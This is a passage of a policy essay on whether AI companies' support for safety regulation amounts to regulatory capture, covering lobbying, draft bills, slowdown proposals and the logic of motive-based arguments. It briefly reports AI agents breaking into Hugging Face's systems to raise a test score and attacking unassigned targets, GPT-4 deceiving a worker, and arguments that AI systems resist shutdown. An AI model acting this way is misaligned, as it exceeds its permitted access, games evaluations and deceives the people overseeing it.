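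On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. On these early figures, opponents of stricter rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology call safety advocates "doomers" who promote rules that will favour Anthropic. David Sacks has since launched a super PAC too. The newspaper describes OpenAI as a backer, but Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave his own money. Still, when Altman was calling for a slower pace in September, Brockman was one of the largest donors to a group fighting regulation.

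The AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. Regardless of the results, the spending shows how far apart the companies are. Meta and a16z spent so much to prevent strict rules that the AI industry as a whole can't sensibly be accused of wanting them. The accusation has to be about Anthropic, which paid to elect people who would pass laws its competitors opposed. Anthropic would have done this if it wanted an advantage over them, and also if it believed what it says about the danger.

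### Do technology companies seek barriers to competition?

Although he opposes a central AI regulator, the policy analyst Dean Ball writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for "regulatory moats" that would keep competitors out. The record up to 2025 is consistent with this. Ball worries more that other groups with reason to fear AI, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could press a central regulator for rules that protect their jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check an AI system's output.

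Ball offers no count of lobbying campaigns to support this, and he narrows it in a footnote. He says there that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones, as Amazon did by growing in ways that antitrust law did not catch. One counterexample is Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion in 2021 that websites should keep their legal immunity for what users post only if they had systems for removing illegal material. Facebook already had such systems, and a small competitor would have had to pay for them.

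Regulation can also benefit a company without keeping competitors out. Under Ball's own plan, frontier developers could opt into oversight by government-approved private bodies and in return be protected from lawsuits over what their customers did with the models. He argues that this would raise safety standards faster than a government agency could. The legal protection would also be worth a great deal to a company that feared a ruinous lawsuit, so liability protection, like licensing, could be a sign of regulatory capture.

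### What businesses tell federal agencies

Ball thinks capture often happens without corruption, because regulators have to rely on firms that know more than they do. In an extreme form, which legal scholars call "information capture", companies send an agency so much technical material that nobody else can keep up, and so gain control over the decision.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the written comments that Americans can send to federal agencies about proposed rules. They examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies, after removing very short comments and mass mailings. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group. The researchers used a language model to find the sources each comment cited. They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter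 would cite in a comment of the same length, adjusting for organisations that commented often and topics that attracted more citations.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except private individuals. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. The ratio was 2.3 for civil society groups, 2.2 for government bodies and 1.7 for trade associations. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but when they did, they relied more on papers that had not been peer reviewed.

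This is good evidence against the simple claim that companies overwhelm agencies with more citations than anyone else can match. It also reflects badly on an industry that keeps asking for "evidence-based" policy. But citations are only a rough measure of information. An AI company can tell a regulator something nobody else knows, such as its own unpublished test results, without citing anything. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them. The study also compares comments of equal length, so a company could still supply more material in total by writing more.

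Most importantly, Tran and colleagues could not measure what the comments achieved, since many of the proposals have not yet led to any regulation. They summarise earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence over final rules. Companies can also influence policy through private lobbying, testimony and the press, none of which appears in these files. "Business" here means any firm that sent a comment, so the figures are weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular.

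### The call for a slowdown

The companies' public positions changed quickly in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models, which went further than an executive order Trump had issued. By mid-July, he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed that outsiders should test these models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

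That month a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman paused OpenAI's model training. He then said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared at the end of July. Along with rank-and-file employees, its signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Zhao's signature seems at odds with Meta's campaign spending, which suggests that a company's researchers and its lobbyists can want different things.

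Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He argued that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

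He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

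Amodei mentions in the essay that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture because it supports regulation. His accusers can also quote his statement that a coordinated slowdown would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An equal slowdown would keep the leading company ahead, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was in the lead at the time. But a sincere safety advocate would also want competitors to slow down.

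*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. The endorsements were not binding. Three days later, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

### The White House Accord

The companies instead got a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei later wrote that it called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are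 due by 31 January 2027.

As critics of Big Tech roughly predicted, alarm about catastrophe produced promises that the companies can break without penalty. That doesn't mean the companies planned it. The administration had resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI, so a company that sincerely wanted a law would probably have signed the Accord too. Voluntary promises become suspicious when a company uses them to argue against legislation, but Amodei kept asking for legislation.

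### Anthropic's leaked bill

The most damaging evidence about Anthropic came from a document it had not meant to publish. Anthropic had already proposed a framework for federal law in June. As The Decoder describes it, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, and the government could block risky models.

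In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

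The figures of $1 billion and 50 people match those in California's SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks a company has to plan for and report, while the draft used them to limit what the government could stop. A regulator who thought a model would probably become dangerous in six months could have found it hard to act, because the danger was not yet imminent.

Anthropic had a recent reason to want such a limit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). Any company would want clearer rules after that, and they may well be good policy, but rules can be clear without requiring so much before the government can act.

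Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought it might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release, and that it read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes advocates as "viscerally angry" and reports that the company promised changes.

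Their anger is hard to reconcile with the idea that they serve Anthropic without noticing. But Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose rules that would really hurt them. This time advocates noticed because a journalist had obtained the text. Small details can decide whether a law restrains anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another proposed federal framework, under which a government centre would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and a developer could release the model if the testers missed their deadline.

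EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei distanced himself from the draft on 7 December, saying that some congressional offices had asked for it, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task. In October, a company spokesperson had defended the bill as a faithful version of the June framework. If both statements are true, Anthropic was lobbying Congress with a text that its chief executive had not read, and his essays are a poor guide to what its lobbyists ask for.

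### The November proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, asks for far more than the leaked draft. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way of pacing the most advanced models. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can make it safe.

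Parekh sets out the important changes in Amodei's proposal. Developers would have to assess even models that they use only internally, since these can also go wrong or be stolen. The government could block a model's training as well as its release if its safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. This power, which Parekh calls close to "a license to train", would apply even without an imminent danger. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued. On both points, Amodei asks for less protection than a company trying to escape regulation would want.

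He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The law would make Anthropic wait four to six times as long as its voluntary rule does, but its rivals would have to wait too. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

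Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards, and disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. But they gave government no role and did not say who would enforce the limits. VandeHei and Allen also list Google DeepMind among the companies that pleaded for strict limits that day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and added that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position". Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

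The suspicion of regulatory capture fits Amodei's November essay better than it fits anything the large companies had asked for since Altman's testimony in 2023. A government agency that decides who may train a frontier model could protect the companies already doing so. It could also stop Anthropic's next model, which makes the proposal a serious concession for a newly listed company.

Anthropic has given up little so far by making the offer. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for the proposals outside the company, and Trump would have to sign any bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Committees will then start drafting legislation, and Anthropic's lobbyists will have to choose between the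 terms in the November essay and the October draft.

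## Who would gain from the rules that safety advocates propose

Who would gain from a rule depends on what it costs, who has to pay and what it stops them from doing. Lobbying records show what companies wanted or expected, but a rule can help established companies that opposed it or hurt companies that asked for it.

### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a law requires every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on safety reports. A firm earning $20 million a year would spend 10 percent of its revenue on them, and a firm earning $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent. The small firm might have to cancel a product or find a new investor, while the large firm would hardly be affected. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from financial regulation, warns that heavy costs can entrench incumbents by ensuring that "only large labs can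 afford to comply".

If the law exempts firms that earn $500 million or less, the firm earning $20 million pays nothing. The hardest-hit firm is then one that has just passed $500 million, and it pays 0.4 percent of its revenue. That is still 20 times the share that the largest firm pays, but the cost probably wouldn't ruin the smaller firm.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and place the heaviest duties on developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. In California, a developer below the revenue threshold that trains such a model doesn't need a full safety framework, but it still has to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious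 incidents.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whereas the amended law uses a revenue threshold. A start-up that has raised $2 billion but has nothing to sell yet could easily cross the spending threshold while staying below the revenue threshold. The amended law makes it easier for new companies to compete, but it also requires less of a start-up whose model may be as dangerous as any other developer's.

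Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Ball points out that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading developers will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The revenue test in both laws prevents most of this, but it doesn't prevent the opposite problem, in which capable models fall below the threshold because developers keep learning to do more with less computing power. In 2025, Ball estimated that efficiency was improving by about 400 percent a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take a fifth as many next year, and a developer could reach it without coming under either law.

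### What happened under European data protection law

AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, but economists have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors they used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. Soon after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the concentration of the vendor market, measured by the sum of the vendors' squared market shares, rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors, although both had lobbied against strict versions of the law.

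Most of this effect was temporary. By the end of 2018 the overall number of vendors and market concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, but the change lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect on apps in Google's store, estimating that the law caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the launch of new ones. Some of those apps may have made their money by misusing personal data, in which case their loss was partly the purpose of the law.

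SB 53 exempts small firms from its main duties, whereas the European law gave them few exemptions, so the comparison probably overstates the danger from paperwork. But the websites' behaviour suggests another danger. The European law made sites answerable for how their vendors handled data, and they may have preferred well-known vendors because those seemed safer. An AI law could likewise push banks or hospitals towards well-known developers if it made them responsible for the models they buy. Exempting small developers wouldn't help them much then, because customers would still have a reason to avoid them.

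### Who pays for each kind of rule

Reporting duties cost the leading developers little because they already publish safety frameworks. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a former congressional staffer who said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which spares them new costs and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". The company just behind the leaders faces the highest costs because it has to set up the same reporting from scratch. Newcomers get some benefit in return, because they can copy published frameworks and learn from other companies' incidents.

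An outside audit requires the developer to pay the auditor, give up staff time and possibly delay a release. If good auditors are scarce, the largest developers will probably get them first. A leading developer gains most from an audit that checks little, because it gets a certificate to show customers and courts without much scrutiny. A newcomer might gain from a strict audit, since it has no reputation and needs some other way to show that its model is safe.

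Licensing comes closest to what the investors fear because it imposes a delay as well as a fee. While an agency considers an application, an established company can keep selling the models it has already licensed. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and waits six months needs another $60 million before it earns anything. However, an incumbent could lose the most if the agency rejects a model that cost it billions. Whether licensing protects the leading companies therefore depends largely on how often the agency rejects their models.

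Liability requires no payment in advance, so it is easier on small developers, whether they are careful or careless. A firm worth $20 million that causes $1 billion in damage can pay at most 2 percent of that, so it has less reason to take care than a firm that could pay in full. Legislators could require insurance, but insurers would then influence who can build a model, and they would probably charge unknown firms more.

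The effect of any duty also depends on which firms in the supply chain bear it. Many businesses adapt a model bought from a frontier developer. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* uses a mathematical model of such a chain, with a general-purpose producer and a specialist who adapts its technology. In some cases, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist led to less investment in safety than no rules at all, while suitable rules for both could leave both better off. This is a theoretical result, and its authors acknowledge that few real cases exist to compare it with. But frontier developers have a motive to seek rules that fall mainly on the specialists. One European policy specialist told Wei and colleagues that captured rules might shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the firms that deploy them. Frontier developers would then gain at the expense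 of their own customers, including many of the start-ups that investors want to protect.

Limits on open-weight releases would most clearly benefit companies that sell access to closed models, because they would lose a free competitor. The limits would hurt open-weight developers and the start-ups and universities that use their models. A rule can have this effect without mentioning open models. If it requires developers to monitor their users or withdraw a dangerous model, closed developers can comply but open-weight developers can't, because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control once they publish the weights. This loss of control is also the safety argument for limiting open releases. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the best open models probably outweighed their added risk, but that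 this could change with more capable ones.

Developers of closed models might gain less from limits on open-weight models than critics expect. An American law can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users could turn to Chinese models. Such limits also face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

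A general halt on training would restrict the leading companies most, because they are the ones about to train something new, but it may also preserve their lead, since each company would keep its place for as long as the halt lasted. If the law instead set a ceiling at the level of today's best model, the other companies could keep working until they reached it. Erickson estimates that the best open models would get there in about four months. Safety advocates who want to avoid favouring the leaders therefore have a reason to prefer a ceiling, but a ceiling would also let more companies build models as dangerous as today's most capable ones.

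Under either design, the leading companies could save money on training while still selling their existing models, which is why critics see a cartel. But investors in these companies are mostly paying for growth, and a long halt could cost them much more than it saved. Nvidia would lose chip orders, and patients would wait longer for any treatments that better AI might have found.

### How companies influence the details

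Companies have good reason to try to influence the wording of a rule, since so much depends on it. Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest *and* industry influence brought it about. This definition excludes laws that favour large firms if those firms did nothing to shape them, and laws that benefit the public even if a company successfully lobbied for them.

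In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, most of them American, from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They invited nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They gave the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. The answers most often included:

- agenda-setting, in 15 interviews, such as telling legislators that regulation would help China win a race, or publishing voluntary policies that become the starting point for a law
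- advocacy, in 13, including private meetings and dinners
- influence over academics, in 10, who often need a company's money or computing power for their research
- control of information, in 9, mainly by withholding it
- the social or technical status of people in the industry, in 7, and influence over the media, also in 7

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers were not seeking such barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success, a reason that no longer applies. The other, an economist, argued more convincingly that barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". The $2 million of paperwork in the example above would add only 0.2 percent to the cost of a billion-dollar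 run. The argument is weaker for licensing, which could stop a company from using a model it had paid to train.

These interviews record what informed people believed before any major AI law was in force. The sample was small and not random. The lead author held a fellowship at RAND, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, so someone who distrusts the safety movement's funders might discount the finding. But the researchers also reported that most of the experts they interviewed did not think American AI policy had been captured yet, and warned against saying that it had.

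The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* takes a harsher view. It lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases of them in 100 news articles. The articles appeared around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, when journalists were especially likely to be writing about lobbying. The count is good evidence that companies tried many kinds of influence, but it doesn't show how often they changed a rule.

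Thomas Metcalf is more worried about safety rules themselves. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would be likely to create, and urges caution. Safety might be especially vulnerable because a few companies understand the most capable models much better than any regulator does, and a frightened public may find it hard to tell a useful test from a useless one. These conditions are a reason to expect companies to have influence, but much less of a reason to expect them to use it for strict rules, since the same conditions would also help a company that wanted weak ones.

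### The June 2026 order

In the summer of 2026 the American government came close to licensing frontier models, and the first company it stopped was Anthropic. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that security agencies were to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and that developers could volunteer to find out whether an unreleased model qualified for the scheme. The order stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licence.

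Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable only that week. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify any national security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable's vulnerabilities. The department lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

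By then the government had also intervened at OpenAI. At the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it did not get approval for a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees and adds that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify for a licence.

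Anthropic lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks while its customers could get comparable ones elsewhere, and OpenAI had to postpone most of a launch. If licensing protects incumbents, these companies should have gained. Some of the benefit may have gone abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could hand Chinese developers a victory. Small American developers were not directly affected, but one that caught up with the leaders would have to satisfy unpublished requirements, probably with fewer contacts in Washington to ask about them.

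The episode also shows that raising alarm about AI can hurt the company that does it. The process that led to the June order began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. If Anthropic was trying to win protective rules, the announcement backfired badly.

However, this tested unwritten licensing, which mainly increases the power of whoever grants the licence. The Center for American Progress points out that the president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. It suspects a grudge, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*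 calls this danger the inverse of capture, since a regulator with enough power could retaliate against companies that fall out of political favour.

This kind of unpredictable power made ordinary regulation look attractive. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The administration instead kept its framework secret. It reportedly finished the text in August, but in October Conner was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

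### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise outside the companies, so that governments and civil society can check what companies tell them. They also want independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors, and would enforce stricter limits on the jobs that officials can take after leaving government. But regulators need people who understand the industry, and some of those people will not join an agency if they can't go back.

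Outside groups also need to be involved early. One of the European experts said that the stage before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the draft law looks like. Consultation takes time, though, and AI develops quickly. Most of the experts doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence, and one thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Many saw little that could be done about officials who admire technology executives or share their assumptions.

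The June order also prompted proposals to restrain the regulator. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Disclosure and review would especially help small developers, who could learn why the government had restricted their model and challenge the reasons in court, even without contacts in the White House.

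In Ball's plan for private oversight, several approved bodies would compete on cost and methods, so no single body would control the field. Developers could then choose the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government that can recognise poor supervision, so his plan still needs public expertise. Dickinson would mostly avoid special rules for AI and rely on general law about harm, fraud and contracts, which applies to everyone and is harder for one industry to shape. For catastrophes, this has the same weakness as relying on liability.

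Legislators can also revise a rule when its effects change. California's law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Updates could keep the law from spreading to small firms or missing efficient new models. The annual review also gives companies a chance to lobby for definitions that exclude them.

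## Whether a speaker's motive bears on a probability estimate

Evidence that an AI regulation would enrich a company helps in judging the regulation, but many critics also use it to judge how dangerous AI is. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng (2025) tried to explain why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, in scenarios that he thinks owe more to science fiction than to science. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. Both claims could be true whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 50 percent. A speaker's motive can be a reason to give their estimate less weight, but it doesn't make the estimate false. We can work out how much less weight to give it with a little probability theory.

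### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from instead of by whether it is true. Klement (2002) points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, even if a blow to the head caused the belief. He also imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't show that the position is wrong. If she had lost campaign money by taking the position, voters might admire her courage, but that wouldn't show that she was right.

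A belief's origin does sometimes bear on whether it is true. A belief formed by looking at a nearby object in daylight is probably true, because eyesight is reliable in those conditions. Arguing from a belief's origin that it is false rarely works. Wishful thinking and a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, are both unreliable, but they are sometimes right. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic must show that it came from a source that is wrong more often than it is right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe.

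A critic who cites Dario Amodei's shares in Anthropic as evidence that AI risk is low would have to show that people with such shares warn more often when the danger is small than when it is large. This is possible, because a company that knew its product might kill everyone could keep quiet to avoid a ban, while a company with a harmless product could boast that it was dangerous. But most critics cite only the shares, without the evidence needed to show that this happens.

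Klement does find a fair use for motives. People often argue that there must be good evidence for a claim because so many experts believe it. A critic can reply that salaries or social pressure explain the belief better. If the reply succeeds, the argument from expert belief fails, and the claim's probability depends on the other evidence. Ng's explanations are most useful as this kind of reply. They give a reason not to be impressed that AI executives are worried, but they don't address the executives' arguments.

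### Attacks on a speaker's interests

An ad hominem argument responds to a claim by criticising the person who made it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, Hans Hansen describes the circumstantial version as an allegation that self-interest, not good evidence, supports a person's position. His example is a set of studies in which factory owners find that their pollution is within the law. The studies could be sound even if people reject them as self-serving.

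Douglas Walton used the word "circumstantial" differently, for the charge that people don't practise what they preach. AI executives face this charge because they keep building the technology they say they fear. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010), a parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." Walton thinks the reply is reasonable if the child is only questioning the parent's sincerity, but a fallacy if the child concludes that the argument against smoking is worthless. The parent can also explain the inconsistency by saying that nicotine is addictive. AI executives offer a similar explanation when they say that less careful rivals would carry on without them. If that explanation is weak, it casts doubt on the executives' sincerity but doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

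Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, illustrate the charge of self-interest with an example in which Wilma says that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. They consider Bob's remark a good contribution to the discussion, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her position. But they note that Bob could also object if she said acid rain was serious, by asking why she works for a company that causes it.

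Amodei is in much the same position. When he warns about AI, critics say he wants protective rules or ask why he is still building it. If he reassured people, they could say he was protecting his sales. An objection that critics could raise against anything he said doesn't help anyone decide whether a given statement is true. Krabbe and Walton conclude that a charge of bias shifts the burden of proof but must leave the accused some way to meet it. Wilma could cite an investigation by an independent agency. An AI company could cite tests by outside evaluators such as METR, so it matters a great deal whether those evaluators are independent.

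David Hitchcock goes further in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, arguing that people who allege bias seldom make the mistake the textbooks describe. In a 2005 talk, a Canadian climate scientist showed a slide saying that people who would lose from a change of policy backed nearly all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock asked whether he meant this as a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and the scientist replied, "Exactly!" Hitchcock considers such a warning legitimate. His defence supports much of what critics say about AI companies, but it doesn't support inferring from a company's motives that the risk is low. The climate example also shows that either side can use the argument, since here a scientist used it to defend an alarming forecast.

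### Claims that rest on the speaker's word

A speaker's motives matter more when an argument contains claims the listener can't check. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, observes that speakers often ask listeners to take premises on trust. People are generally truthful when they have nothing to gain, so a bare assertion normally counts as some evidence. But if the speaker has a vested interest, a listener who knows nothing else about the premise can reasonably stay sceptical.

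Readers of Anthropic's November 2025 cyberattack report had to take some of its details on trust because they could not verify them. LeCun's point about the company's motives gave them good reason to treat those details with caution, but little reason to doubt that Chinese groups were using language models, which Volexity had reported independently. By contrast, anyone can examine the steps of an argument that a system pursuing almost any goal would resist being switched off, and their soundness does not depend on whether they appear in a company's blog post or a philosophy journal.

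Most people can't assess every step of the argument, even when it is public. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the experts' credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records. Interests matter more for AI catastrophe than for most subjects because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

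Goldman also suggests that a novice can learn something by watching two experts debate. An expert who answers every point probably knows more than one who leaves points unanswered, although a polished speaker can make a bad answer look good. By this standard, someone who responds to an argument about AI only by mentioning the speaker's shares has not answered it.

Motives still matter a little when every premise is true and can be checked, because a speaker with a stake in the conclusion may leave out opposing evidence. OpenAI's story about GPT-4 deceiving a worker, for example, omitted how much the experimenters had helped. A known motive is a reason to look for such omissions, but the critic still has to find an actual omission.

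Listeners can also overreact to a charge of bias. Audrey Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious prejudice can make a personal attack effective even when the audience recognises that it is irrelevant. Bondy adds that the opposite also happens, as when a well-dressed man behind a podium keeps more credibility than his record deserves. A calculation can show how much a charge of bias should change a listener's estimate, though it can't remove these habits.

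### A worked example

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat an argument's strength as a matter of degree. It depends on how likely the listener already thought the claim was and on how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from the alternatives. The figures below for the danger and for speakers' honesty are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a listener starts with a 5 percent probability that the risk from AI is serious. An independent expert would warn about it with probability 0.6 if it is serious and 0.2 if it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is serious in 50, and the expert warns in 30 of them. The expert also warns in 190 of the other 950. The risk is therefore serious in 30 of the 220 cases with a warning, or about 14 percent. The strength of the warning is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the risk is serious divided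 by its probability if the risk is not serious, or 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3.

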